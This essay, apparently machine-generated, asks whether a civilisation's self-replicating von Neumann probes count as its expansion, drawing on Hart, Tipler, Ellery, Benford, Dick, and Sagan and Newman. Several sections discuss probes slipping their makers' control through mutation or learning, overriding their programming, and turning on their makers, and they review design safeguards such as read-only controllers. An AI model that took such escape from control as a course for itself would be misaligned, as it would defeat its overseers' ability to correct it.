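# Are a Civilisation's Self-Replicating Probes an Extension of the Civilisation?

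## Self-replicating probes and what "the same thing" could mean

A self-replicating probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from the materials it finds there, and sends the copies on to further stars. Most writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. The idea interests astronomers because a civilisation would need to launch only a few probes, and on most estimates these and their copies could spread across the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Much of the debate over whether other civilisations exist therefore treats a galaxy full of a civilisation's machines as one it has settled.

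The "sender" here is the civilisation, or the group within it, that designs and launches the first probes. "Expansion" means lasting occupation or use of other star systems, not just visiting or watching them. If the sender's machines end up working in a thousand star systems while the sender stays at home, it is not obvious that the sender has expanded. Writers on the subject seldom put the question in these terms, and many assume an answer without arguing for it when they choose a word such as "colonise" or "proxy".

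### A machine that copies itself

Von Neumann started from the puzzle of how living things can have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods more complicated ones. A machine that builds another machine needs a complete description of the product as well as the equipment to carry the description out. One would therefore expect the product to be simpler than its builder, and each machine in a line of such machines to be simpler than the last.

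Von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, resolved the conflict with a design in three parts. He placed the machine in an imagined reservoir where all the elementary components it could need float in large numbers. Part A builds whatever a coded instruction describes. Part B copies any instruction without acting on it. Part C is a controller. It makes A build the object that the instruction describes, makes B copy the instruction, puts the copy inside the new object, and then separates the new object from the old machine to "turn it loose". If the instruction describes A, B and C together, the machine builds a second A, B and C and gives them their own copy of the instruction. This produces a second complete machine.

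If a machine had to contain a description of everything inside it, that description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the early history of self-reproducing machines, explains how the design avoids this by using the instruction tape twice. The building part reads the tape as orders, while the copying part duplicates it without interpreting it, so the tape never has to describe itself.

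The same design can also make other objects. If the instruction describes the machine plus some other object, F, such as a telescope or a mine, each round of copying yields a new machine and an F. Von Neumann noticed that if the part of the instruction that describes F changes by accident, the altered machine and its descendants still reproduce, but they make a different object, F′, instead of F. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he wanted machines that could pass on mutations because he hoped that they would evolve towards harder tasks. He left fuel, energy and self-repair out of the design, all of which a spacecraft would need.

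### From the theory to a spacecraft

The name "von Neumann probe" is slightly misleading. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever connected his machine with interstellar travel. They credit the first such proposal in the scientific literature to Michael Arbib, who in 1974 imagined machines that would make themselves out of interstellar gas. The machines would reproduce each time they had travelled a fixed distance from home, forming a growing sphere of uniform density. Arbib then asked what would happen if they started to mutate.

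The first engineering study came six years later. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, took Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed flight past nearby Barnard's star, and enlarged it so that the craft could stop and copy itself. The probe would weigh about 10.7 million tonnes at launch, most of it fusion fuel, and would reach Barnard's star in some fifty years at about 12 per cent of the speed of light. There it would orbit a giant planet's moon and land a 443-tonne package on it. The package would spend 500 years building a factory, which would then produce one new probe every 500 years, with fuel drawn from the giant planet's atmosphere. The first copy would be ready about a thousand years after the original arrived.

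Freitas estimated that one generation, meaning one round of copying, would take roughly a thousand years. He assumed machinery about ten times better than that of his day, and he presented the study as showing that such a probe is plausible, without claiming to have a blueprint. His introduction is relevant to the relation between probe and sender because he wrote there that each device "would become an independent agent", slowly scouting the galaxy for life and civilisation.

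### Fermi's paradox and the crossing times

Self-replicating probes are famous mostly because of Fermi's paradox, the conflict between the time that others have had to reach us and the absence of any sign of them. The name comes from a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 at which the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, examined the recollections of those at the lunch and concluded that Fermi was doubting whether interstellar travel is feasible, not whether extraterrestrials exist. The astronomer Michael Hart made the argument that now carries Fermi's name.

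Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He allowed that some might have visited without settling. He reasoned that any other intelligent beings in the galaxy would in time have achieved space travel and colonised the galaxy, as humans have colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

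The reasoning depends on how long it would take to colonise the galaxy, which Hart estimated by imagining humans doing it. In his scenario, we send expeditions at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light years. Each new colony then sends out expeditions of its own. With no pause between trips, the frontier expands at a tenth of the speed of light and passes over most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. Hart rounded up and concluded that anyone who had started more than 2 million years ago would have had ample time to get here.

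He added that lack of time could explain their absence only through an odd coincidence. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 periods of 2 million years. The first species to travel between the stars would have needed all of those periods to appear, and the second, ourselves, would have appeared less than one period later.

Other estimates are longer, mainly because they assume slower ships or longer stops. Freitas's design needs about a thousand years at each stop to produce a probe, which then flies for about fifty years. If every hop were about six light years, the distance to Barnard's star, a wave of his probes would need around 11 million years to cover the distance Hart had in mind. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, gives the usual range as 1 million to 100 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, some 45 times the longest estimate in that range. Ćirković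 also cites calculations that the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is nearly 2 billion years older than ours, which gives most possible senders a long head start.

Gray objects that this is not a paradox. The conclusion follows only if interstellar travel is feasible, the galaxy would fill quickly, the Earth would be one of the worlds occupied, and the occupation would last for many millions of years. Nobody knows that any of these is true. The objection seems fair, but the numbers do show that we can't avoid the conclusion just by supposing that the galaxy is too big.

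Hart's argument was about settlers, and it mentions robots in only one sentence, as possible crew for a ship carrying frozen embryos. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-copying machines. The biologist Leonard Ornstein, answering Tipler in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), described the machines as the extraterrestrials' "proxies". The substitution makes the argument stronger in one respect, since a machine needs no air and can wait out a long voyage. It also adds the premise that when the machines arrive somewhere, the civilisation has arrived, or at least part of it. Hart could take this for granted because his colonists were themselves members of the civilisation. The paradox would remain even if the premise were false, since, as Ćirković points out, the probes make it worse but it does not depend on them.

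### Signal delay

Humans have never given orders over the distances that could separate a sender from its probes. Suppose a sender decides that its probes should stop copying themselves, and one of them is 50,000 light years away. Because no signal travels faster than light, the order takes at least 50,000 years to reach that probe, and the sender waits at least another 50,000 years to learn whether it complied.

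If a report from that same probe prompted the order, the report was already 50,000 years old when it arrived. At Freitas's figure of a thousand years per generation, about a hundred rounds of copying could separate the event that worried the sender from the arrival of its response. The order would then reach remote descendants of the machine it was meant for, if it reached anything.

The sender changes too. Hart made this point while arguing against the suggestion that extraterrestrials stay at home because they prefer contemplation. He wrote that the inhabitants of a planet in 599,000 BC might well care less about spiritual matters than their ancestors had in 600,000 BC, and he thought a thousand years was enough for such a shift. A sender waits a hundred times as long for its reply, and by then it may no longer want what it asked for.

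The delay rules out control in the ordinary sense, where someone watches, notices a mistake and corrects it. It doesn't prove that a distant probe has broken away from its sender, since the probe might follow its first instructions faithfully for a million years without supervision. If anything ties the probe to its sender at that range, the probe must carry it, in its instructions or in whatever it has in place of a character.

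### Four claims in one question

The question of whether the probes are "the same thing" as the civilisation expanding covers at least four claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

One claim is that sending probes and expanding are the same act. Freitas's design is a good test of this claim. A factory that mines a moon and a giant planet for centuries makes lasting use of another star system by any ordinary standard, but none of the metal or fuel goes home. To count this as the sender's expansion, we have to treat the machines' use of the system as the sender's. A probe that photographs a planet and then shuts down doesn't raise this difficulty, because nobody is occupying anything. Hart's Fact A depends on the same distinction between visiting and staying.

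A different claim is that sender and probe are the same agent, so that whatever the probe does, the sender does. Taken strictly, Ornstein's word "proxies" fits this claim, because we ordinarily attribute a proxy's acts to whoever appointed it. Freitas's "independent agent" implies instead that the probe's acts are its own. But neither man was doing philosophy, and these are passing phrases, so we shouldn't read too much into them.

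Another claim is that sender and probe have the same goals. People tend to confuse this with the claim that they are the same agent, but human cases show the difference. Two rival prospectors are different people even though they want the same gold, and a soldier who becomes a farmer is still the same person with new goals. Similarly, a probe could have exactly the same goals as its sender and be a separate agent, or it could remain an extension of the sender after its goals had changed.

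The last claim is that probes and settlers would give an observer the same evidence about the civilisation behind them. The literature roughly assumes this when the observer finds nothing. Ćirković states the paradox in terms of visits made either in person or through probes, and treats the two alike. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, more carefully separates a biological species gradually settling inviting worlds from the "indifferent, machine-like expansion" of probes. Settlers might pass over poor planets and leave gaps in the region they settle, while machines would probably be less selective, so an empty solar system is harder to reconcile with probes than with settlers.

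The differences grow when the observer does find something. The observer could at least ask settlers where they came from. *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) concludes that an alien probe that could not copy itself would most likely have come from within about 1,000 light years, and a self-copying one from far beyond that.

The machine that also makes an F shows how the claim about acts can hold while the claim about goals fails. Suppose a civilisation wants living space around other stars and launches probes whose instructions describe the probe itself plus a habitat. These probes are its only programme of expansion. Some generations later, an error enters the habitat part of the instructions, and from then on one line of probes builds sealed tanks with no air in them. The copying continues as before. The civilisation's machinery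 still fills one system after another and remains there, so an astronomer mapping the spread would see no change at the point where the error happened. But the machines in that line now work towards something the civilisation never wanted and cannot use.

Someone might reply that the expansion stopped when the habitats did. One can use the word that way, but doing so builds a condition about goals into the meaning of "expansion", and whether it belongs there is part of the dispute. The opposite case is simpler. If a sender wants only knowledge and launches scouts that copy themselves, report home and switch off, the scouts share its goals completely without expanding anything.

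There are three possible answers to whether a civilisation's self-replicating probes are an extension of it. The first is yes, because the civilisation spreads through its probes and occupies whatever they occupy. The second is no, because the probes become separate agents with their own course and perhaps their own purposes, so they are expanding but the civilisation isn't. The third is also no, because sending probes and expanding are different projects, and a civilisation may do the first with no interest in the second.

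The two negative answers are compatible, since a sender might launch machines only to look around and then lose control of them. They also fail in different circumstances. Perfect copying and perfect obedience would largely answer the worry about other agents, but not the objection about different projects, because machines sent only to look around would still be scouts however well they obeyed.

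## The view that the probes are the civilisation

The claim that the probes are the civilisation could mean that they are its tools, and that it occupies whatever they occupy on its behalf. It could also mean that they are its successor, a machine population that continues the civilisation in another form. These two readings are in tension, because a successor needs some standing of its own, which a tool must lack to count as an extension of its owner. Frank Tipler, whose argument made self-copying probes famous, made both claims in the same paper.

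### Tipler's argument

Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a paper he published in English in 1980, began with species that want to talk to each other by radio. He assumed that our development is typical, so any such species would have rockets at least as good as ours. He also assumed that its computer technology would be more advanced than ours, and that it would have a "self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level", which experts of the time expected humans to have within a century. A universal constructor is a machine that can build anything, including itself, given the materials and a program.

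He then asked how such a species could explore using the fewest of its own resources. It can't use the metal and ice around another star without sending a machine there, so it would send one self-copying machine that could get its materials from the local asteroids and comets.

Even the rockets of 1980 could spread self-replicating probes across the galaxy. A chemical rocket that swings past Jupiter, dives close to the Sun and fires its engine there could leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres per second, or 0.03 per cent of the speed of light. It would take between 10,000 and 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars, and a wave of such probes would cross the galaxy in about 300 million years. The probes could also build better rockets than the ones that brought them. If they flew at 5 per cent of the speed of light between stars five light years apart, and took 100 years to copy themselves,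 each step would take 200 years and crossing the galaxy would take 4 million years.

Tipler estimated that a slow probe would cost under a billion dollars. Sending three would make total failure very unlikely, at about a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. In his 1982 reply to critics in Physics Today, he raised the estimate to between 3 billion and 30 billion dollars per probe, assuming a payload of 1,000 tons. To accelerate and stop that payload, the craft would have to weigh 10,000 times as much at launch if it left from the outer solar system, and 100,000 times as much if it left from the ground. Nearly all of that weight is fuel, which he priced as petrol. He also assumed a speed of only 30 kilometres per second, a third of his earlier figure. At that speed, crossing the galaxy would take about a billion years unless later generations of probes flew faster.

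The last step applies Hart's argument to machines. No probes are here, so no species built them early enough for them to arrive. Tipler used the number of stars old enough to have hosted a communicating species to calculate that a habitable planet has at most a one in ten billion chance of producing one within five billion years. He concluded that we are the only such species in the galaxy.

Several readers of Physics Today doubted that anyone would commit the resources a probe required. The astronomer Frank Drake calculated that a probe fast enough to give results within about a century would use as much energy as the United States produced in a hundred years. Tipler answered that his probe was slow, and that a fast one would carry fusion fuel rather than draw on the Earth's power stations. Michael Gerver of MIT accepted the price of 30 billion dollars, but could easily believe that the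 chance of any species spending so much on a project with no return for 10,000 years was below one in ten billion. Tipler had derived an equally small probability for biology, and the absence of probes does not show which of the two probabilities is actually that small.

### Where the machines stand in for their makers

Tipler wrote that the key point was that once a von Neumann machine has reached another star system, all the resources of that system are available to the species that controls the machine. He thus treated the machine's arrival as the arrival of its makers. Ornstein's word "proxies" fits this view well. In Physics Today, Ornstein attributed the switch from colonists to machines to the expense and fragility of living crews, and he treated it as a change of vehicle.

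There is a good case for treating a civilisation's probes as an extension of it. An oil company with an unstaffed platform in the North Sea is operating there, and we attribute the operation to the company rather than the platform. Similarly, if a factory is at work on a distant moon and only one party has a purpose for the factory, it seems natural to say that the party is using the moon.

Tipler could also answer the objection that nobody lives in such a colony. His machine could build a large orbiting habitat, synthesise a fertilised egg of its makers' species from stored genetic information, bring it to term in an artificial womb, and have robots raise the child. If the machine's memory was too small for the genetic information, the makers could transmit it once the machine was ready. Members of the makers' species would then live around the other star, as Hart had imagined, without having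 made the trip.

But Tipler added that these people would be free to develop their own civilisation. He evidently didn't think that belonging to the senders' species, or existing because of their programme, made someone part of their civilisation. If the children count as a new civilisation, it is hard to see why the machines that raised them should count as the old one.

The word "controls" is a further problem because the signal delay rules out control in the ordinary sense. Tipler also pointed out that the death of the launching civilisation would not stop the probes. They would still be tools then, but the resources they gathered would no longer be available to anyone.

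Most of Tipler's argument doesn't depend on whether the probes are the civilisation. His technological premises concern only the makers. The launch depends on what the makers want and what they expect the machines to do, even if that expectation is wrong. To cross the galaxy, the machines only have to keep copying themselves and moving on. They could do so for their makers' reasons, for their own, or with no more reason than a bacterium has.

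To infer anything from an empty solar system, we also have to assume that the machines would leave something for us to find. Tipler argued that they would probably have come when the Earth had only single-celled life, with nobody to hide from, and that their debris should fill the asteroid belt. But the machines could leave such traces without caring about their makers' aims.

If the second generation of probes stopped obeying their makers but kept copying themselves, Tipler's conclusion would still hold. Their disobedience would, however, matter a great deal to whether the makers had colonised anything. The absence of probes may mean that nobody launched any, but this argument works equally well whether the probes are their makers' instruments or strangers to them. Even if the argument succeeds, then, it doesn't support the view that the probes are the civilisation.

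### Keeping the machines obedient

Shared goals matter indirectly, because they affect whether anyone would launch probes. Tipler thought that almost any reason for sending radio messages was a better reason for sending a probe. A probe needn't guess which frequency the other side is listening to, and if nothing else worked, it could build a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles long and put it in orbit around their planet. He also argued that every living thing on Earth has a dispersal phase, so at least some groups within an intelligent species would try to spread. Colonies, he added, would help a species survive a nuclear war or the death of its star. A species gets that last benefit only if the machines do what it built them to do, so one that expects to lose control of them has a reason not to launch them.

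Tipler saw this objection and gave three answers in the 1980 paper. One was to integrate the control program so closely with the rest that a copy without it would not work. In von Neumann's terms, the controls would belong to the part of the instruction on which copying depends, not the part that describes the extra object F, which can change without stopping the copying. This would deal with a copy that had lost its controls, but not obviously with one whose controls still ran but had changed. His other answers were that the probes could found colonies of the makers' species, which would destroy any stray machines, and that the makers might not mind.

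The engineer Ellery gives the fullest recent defence of Tipler in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), arguing from control. If every probe builds two more in each round and carries on building, 24 rounds produce 424 billion probes, which Ellery considers enough to fill the galaxy. Only one civilisation would need to launch probes, and it could then die out. His reasons for launching include reconnaissance before migration and insurance against disaster. The only reason he sees against it is indifference to new information, which every civilisation would have to share to explain a solar system empty of probes.

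Ellery treats runaway machines as a design problem. To exceed its instructions, a probe would have to inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs, and he thinks engineers could restrict these abilities fairly easily. They could put the control system in read-only memory so that it can't learn. They could also store several copies of the program and protect them with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a machine can detect and repair errors. He therefore says that the probe "cannot deviate from its programmed instructions".

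That seems too confident. Ellery also writes that a probe needs a high degree of autonomy to cope with unfamiliar star systems, and that such adaptability implies a capacity to learn or evolve. A read-only controller removes at least some of that capacity.

Ellery's number of generations is misleading too. Twenty-four generations would make enough probes but wouldn't carry them across the galaxy, which is roughly 100,000 light years wide. He assumes trips of about 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, or ten light years each, so a line of probes that copied itself at every stop would need up to 10,000 generations to cross it. He allows that trips would slow as nearby systems filled up, but to cross in 24 trips, the probes would have to fly more than 4,000 light years at a time. The codes would therefore probably have to protect the makers' instructions through thousands of copyings,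 rather than the two dozen he makes his case for.

Even if the probes obeyed perfectly, it isn't clear that Ellery would say the civilisation had expanded. He describes them as explorers, not colonisers, but also calculates how fast they could "colonise" the galaxy. He thinks they would most likely be used to prepare other systems for ships full of settlers, or perhaps to 3D-print people on arrival. On this view the probes are tools, and the civilisation itself expands later, with the people.

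### From tools to heirs

Tipler's remaining answer was that the makers might not mind. He wrote that a von Neumann machine with human-level intelligence would be an intelligent being that makes its own decisions and happens to consist of metal. He noted that human societies have gradually become less racist and extended rights to more people. If that trend continued and other civilisations shared it, they would come to recognise such machines as heirs of the civilisation that invented them, with the same right to freedom as their inventors.

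Tipler also considered species that remained racist. They would probably also regard flesh-and-blood aliens as non-people, and might launch machines to claim the galaxy before the aliens did. He concluded that the launch would happen either way. But a species with these attitudes would be unlikely to accept machines as its heirs, so it would still need his other two answers before it could trust the machines it sent.

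He later gave the idea of heirs more weight. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) called the probes our "mind children" and argued that the fear of losing control of them applies just as much to our biological descendants, because we can't control what those descendants will be like either, and in the far future they won't be *Homo sapiens*. He thought someone must eventually leave the Earth before the Sun destroys it, and that it mattered little whether they were silicon machines or "the more familiar DNA devices". *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (Barrow and Tipler, 1986) had already allowed for successors by describing the beings who colonise the cosmos as "Homo sapiens (or our descendants)".

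The historian of astronomy Steven Dick went further and suggested that the senders may be machines too. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) proposed that we may live in a postbiological universe, in which most intelligence is no longer biological. His premises were that other civilisations could be billions of years old, that a technological civilisation can probably last much longer than a century, and that over such periods cultural change is faster than biological evolution.

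Dick inferred the direction of the change from what he called the Intelligence Principle, the idea that the main force in cultural evolution is the drive to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that passes up the chance may lose out to one that doesn't. Dick expected civilisations to be a mixture of biology and machinery between 100 and 1,000 years into their technological age, and almost certainly machines after that. If civilisations last a billion years and are biological for only about a thousand of them, only one in a million would still be biological.

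The numbers are reliable only if the principle is, and Dick acknowledges that it has little support. He says that no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution exists, and that any such theory couldn't predict our own future, let alone that of extraterrestrials. He is extrapolating from current human trends. Still, the proposal matters here even if it holds for only some civilisations, because a probe sent by machines needn't be a substitute for a body that couldn't make the trip.

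Dick contrasted this with Tipler's picture, in which the self-copying machines have human-level intelligence but a biological species still controls them. This fairly describes Tipler's sentence about resources, but it leaves out his suggestion that the makers might free the machines, which is close to Dick's own view.

By 2015 little of the contrast remained. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) predicted that no carbon-based human would ever cross interstellar space. Artificial intelligences and "human downloads" (people's minds running as software, which others call uploads) would go instead, and he called them "basically the same organism". Taken at face value, this means that the probes' crew and the makers' descendants are the same kind of thing.

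In context, though, Tipler means that both are adapted to life in space and humans are not. Two groups can be the same kind of organism and still be different civilisations, as the Romans and the Han Chinese were. The question also remains open if the sender is itself a machine. Dick wrote that artificial intelligences "or their robotic surrogates" might roam the galaxy, so a machine civilisation could also choose between going itself and sending something else.

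### Whether an heir is the same civilisation

The roboticist Hans Moravec, on whom Dick relied, gives the strongest reason to think that machines could continue a civilisation. Humans once depended almost entirely on their genes, but now also depend on a vast and growing store of cultural information. Intelligent robots, according to Moravec, "could carry on our cultural evolution" without us and without our genes. If a civilisation consists of what its members know, make and pass on, then machines that took over this work would continue the civilisation. Dick therefore suggested widening the word "humanity" to include our artificial progeny.

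Moravec's language was less settled than this suggests. In passages that Dick quotes, Moravec describes the machines as descendants in whom we can take pride, but also says they have "usurped" the human race. In Physics Today, Eric Jones and Barham Smith asked why any product of Darwinian evolution would "gift the Galaxy" to machines when it could send its own genes, a wording that implies the machines are separate from their makers.

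Descent alone does not make a machine population the same civilisation as its makers. Ornstein mentioned Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel's idea that a civilisation might send out cargoes of microbes. The microbes would descend from life on the senders' planet more literally than any machine could, but nobody would say that the civilisation had arrived with them. Tipler's comparison with biological descendants helps less than it seems to, because it shows only that metal heirs need be no more foreign to us than remote biological ones, and both may be very foreign.

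Shared memory looks more promising. Dick pointed out that a parent machine, unlike a human, could pass on everything it knows, and that this would make its most important characteristic effectively immortal. But people can inherit a civilisation's knowledge without joining it. Scholars in ninth-century Baghdad, for example, read Aristotle in Arabic without becoming Greeks. Separate lines of probes would also keep learning different things, so their shared memories would be an ever smaller and older part of what each knew.

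In his foreword to Barrow and Tipler's book, John Wheeler wrote that life's spread through space makes it possible to transmit "the values of humankind" to the remotest future. The philosopher Tomislav Miletić thinks that a probe would carry some of its designers' values from the start. In *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future* (2015), he writes that it would have their programmed goals and the marks of their culture, but also a distinct rational nature of its own. Shared values can't be enough to make the probes the civilisation, because two rival prospectors can share values and still be two people. Shared values may not be necessary either. Most people in Europe no longer hold the values of 1500, and we don't usually conclude that European civilisation has ended.

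Perhaps all three together would make the probes the civilisation, even though none does alone. The objection is that they would still amount to inheritance, and an heir is not the person who left the estate. The philosopher Graham Oppy made a similar point in *Colonising the Galaxies* against Tipler's belief that computers of the far future will bring back the dead. Oppy argued that a perfect simulation of a person is a representation of that person and not the person. He argued that a robot duplicate would not be the person either, because it would probably have no causal connection with the original and there could be many duplicates, perhaps one for each minute of the person's life.

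Oppy was writing about individuals, and only part of this carries over to probes. Probes are causally connected to their makers through the chain of copies going back to the launch. But the problem of numbers remains, because if probes settle a thousand systems and lose touch with one another, they can't each be identical to the one civilisation that sent them.

The best reply is that a civilisation, unlike a person, has only ever lasted by inheritance. Everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead, and we are connected to them by descent, records, institutions and some of their values. If inheritance can't preserve a civilisation, none has ever outlived its members. The problem of numbers is also milder for civilisations than for people, because a thousand settlements can all be parts of one civilisation.

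This reply shows that machines could continue a civilisation, though it works best for machines that grow up within one. Human generations overlap, so the old teach the young, the young argue back, and members are replaced a few at a time. A society whose members moved into machines one by one over several centuries would have the same kind of continuity, which is roughly what Dick had in mind.

A probe carries a copy of the culture as it was at launch. After that, the probe and its sender can do little to change each other, and if the sender survives, there are two populations with a common past. English colonists in America could remain English for generations partly because letters and new arrivals came every year. With thousands of years between messages, it is hard to see what would keep the probes and their sender a single civilisation.

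If the sender dies out, only the probes are left to count as the civilisation, which makes the view easier to accept. Yet nothing about the probes changes on the day the last person at home dies, and they may not hear of it for 50,000 years. Tipler's idea of recognition might help, because the makers could decide before launch that the machines were members of the civilisation, much as a family adopts a child. But he held that this status carries a right to freedom, and machines with that freedom may decide to stop expanding or to pursue something their makers never wanted.

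## The view that the machines become someone else

A self-copying probe might be a separate agent at launch, or it might start as a tool and become one later. Tipler's early critics made both claims, sometimes in the same letter, but the claims need different evidence. The sender's design determines whether a probe is a separate agent at launch, and careful copying afterwards can't change that. Whether it becomes one later depends on how it copies itself, what it learns and how long it keeps going.

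### Giving the galaxy away

Eric Jones and Barham Smith, writing from Los Alamos to Physics Today in 1982, treated the machines as separate from the start. They agreed with Tipler that humanity may well be the galaxy's first technological species, but thought that colonisation by von Neumann machines sounded "very silly". They would rather send human genes "in the original container" than "gift the Galaxy" to sentient machines. They also asked who would pay, and how anyone could guarantee that the machines wouldn't turn on us. They thought it far more important that human migrants would soon follow any sophisticated probes. In computer simulations, our descendants filled the galaxy within 100 million years.

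Jones and Smith described a gift to the machines, which assumes that the machines would be somebody other than us. Their objection depends on the machines being sentient, because a farmer who sends a tractor into a field has not given the field to the tractor. It applies to Tipler's probes, which have human-level intelligence, but much less to Ellery's proposed read-only machines.

Jones and Smith never state the premise behind the question, which seems to be that only descendants of one's own kind count as one's expansion. Their own figure of 100 million years makes that premise hard to defend. That long ago, our ancestors were small mammals among dinosaurs, and migrants who took as long to reach the far side of the galaxy could end up as different from us as we are from those animals. If the migrants would still count as our expansion, likeness can't be what matters, which leaves descent.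 But machines would descend from us too, by design instead of by birth, and Jones and Smith don't explain why only birth should count. If likeness does matter, a machine that kept our languages and science might be closer to us than the last of the migrants.

In a 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, Tipler attacked the distinction between organic and metal descendants. He again called an intelligent metal machine a person, this time because humans are "just a special type of intelligent machine". He added that the known laws of physics allow machine life to continue but doom organic life. Depending on how the universe ends, organic life would be destroyed either by extreme cold and the decay of protons or by extreme heat. If so, anyone who wants descendants forever must eventually accept metal ones. But this gives a species little reason to prefer them for the next billion years.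 Even if a machine is a person, it could be a stranger rather than one of us.

Jones and Smith's premise gives a different answer if the senders are machines themselves. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) imagines a fully computerised civilisation whose colonists travel on the same ships as its explorers. When a ship arrives, it starts a colony and begins building the next ships at once, so exploring and colonising become a single mission. These travellers are the same kind as their senders, so even Jones and Smith's premise would count their spread as expansion.

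Jones and Smith may still be right about motives. We evolved strong feelings about our children and none in particular about machines, and taxpayers might well refuse to pay for someone else to colonise the galaxy. But evolved creatures don't always want whatever spreads their genes, as the popularity of contraception shows, so we can't infer from evolution alone what a species would pay for.

In their picture, the probes also arrive long before the people. Tipler's faster probes would cross the galaxy in 4 million years. If the migrants took the full 100 million, machines would have been at work on the far side for about 96 million years before anyone joined them. What the machines had come to want by then would matter a great deal to the migrants.

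### How the machines might change

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, in another of the 1982 letters, granted that a civilisation might plan far enough ahead to launch self-copying machines, but doubted that this would be wise. He argued that the machines would mutate as living things do, because no template guarantees a perfect copy and cosmic rays would keep altering them. They might malfunction and "change their motivations", or compete for raw materials if the home world ever tried to expand. One might return deranged and try to destroy its makers' biosphere.

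The worry about competition makes sense only if the makers and the machines have separate interests. A civilisation that regarded the probes' holdings as its own would have no reason to object when they mined a distant asteroid. But competition doesn't prove that the makers and the machines are different civilisations, since towns in the same country compete for water.

Benford concluded that a wise society would keep any such machines within a limited distance of home, which he guessed to be a few hundred parsecs, or about 1,000 light years. He pictured thousands of these "spheres of self-interest" in the galaxy, with little overlap. Such a limit would make supervision more practical. At Freitas's figure of a thousand years per generation, probes at the edge would go through only about two generations between an event there and the arrival of the sender's response, compared with a hundred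 for probes 50,000 light years away.

But something has to enforce the limit. If the limit is part of the probes' instructions, it can mutate like the rest of them, and a probe that has lost the limit will cross it. If the sender's patrols enforce it, they have to catch a runaway probe that may have a head start of centuries. Benford's spheres therefore depend on fairly reliable copying, which his own argument for the spheres calls into question. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that errors would accumulate until the probes broke down, which would produce similar spheres even if no sender were wise enough to impose a limit.

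Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj thought that some probes would eventually start to cannibalise others, because a finished probe is a richer and handier source of material than raw rock. A code that made probes recognise and spare one another could prevent this, but the Nadjs argued that the code must eventually fail. By the second law of thermodynamics, making and maintaining information takes energy, and they reasoned that a system that never failed would need an infinite amount. They concluded that a civilisation could have built von Neumann machines even though we see none nearby.

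At most, this shows that no code can be perfect. Making failures very rare takes only a finite amount of energy, and a probe beside a star has plenty. The Nadjs called the time to breakdown "the only real question", but the published part of their letter contains no estimate.

The change they describe is also narrower than a change of motivation, because a cannibal probe still gathers material for copies, as its makers intended, and has lost only a restraint. It may be a broken tool rather than a new agent, much as a tumour is diseased tissue rather than another person. A cosmic ray that ruins a probe's navigation doesn't make it someone else either, because a new agent must still be able to pursue something after the change.

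A probe seems more likely to become someone else through learning than through random damage. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences* (2013) suggests that radiation might alter a probe's intelligence, or that the probe might develop by connecting data in new ways and then override its programming. Tipler had conceded something similar in 1980. According to *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, he wrote that the controlling program would need so much intelligence that it might "go into business for itself", see humans as competitors for the same resources and try to exterminate them. This could happen without any copying error, so comparing each copy with the original might not reveal the problem.

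### Sagan and Newman's refusal

Carl Sagan and William Newman used the danger to reply to Tipler in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains, they called his approach solipsist because it implied that we are the only technological civilisation. That conflicted with the Copernican principle that we have no privileged place in the universe. They thought the lack of probes could mean that other civilisations had decided against building them.

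Their argument starts from exponential growth, which, if it continued, could let the descendants of a single probe use up all the matter in the galaxy in under 2 million years, according to the summary in *Cosmological thinking* (2010). *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) puts the number of probes at about 10⁴⁷ after 150 generations, at which point they would cannibalise each other. The population has to slightly more than double in each generation to reach that number.

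The figure of 10⁴⁷ can't be a realistic count of large spacecraft, because that many probes would outweigh the galaxy even if each weighed one gram. Probes as heavy as Freitas's, at 10.7 million tonnes, would use up the galaxy's mass after a little over 100 doublings. But correcting the figure doesn't help Tipler much, because the material would run out sooner.

The growth argument depends on the assumption that nothing stops the doubling. Ellery thinks 424 billion probes would be enough to fill the galaxy, and Sagan and Newman's total is more than 10³⁵ times larger. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler did. Tipler's explorers have no need to keep multiplying once they have reached every star. The argument therefore shows how much a sender could lose if whatever limits the probes' copying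 ever failed, not that the probes would run away. Sagan and Newman expected a failure because of mutation, as did Benford.

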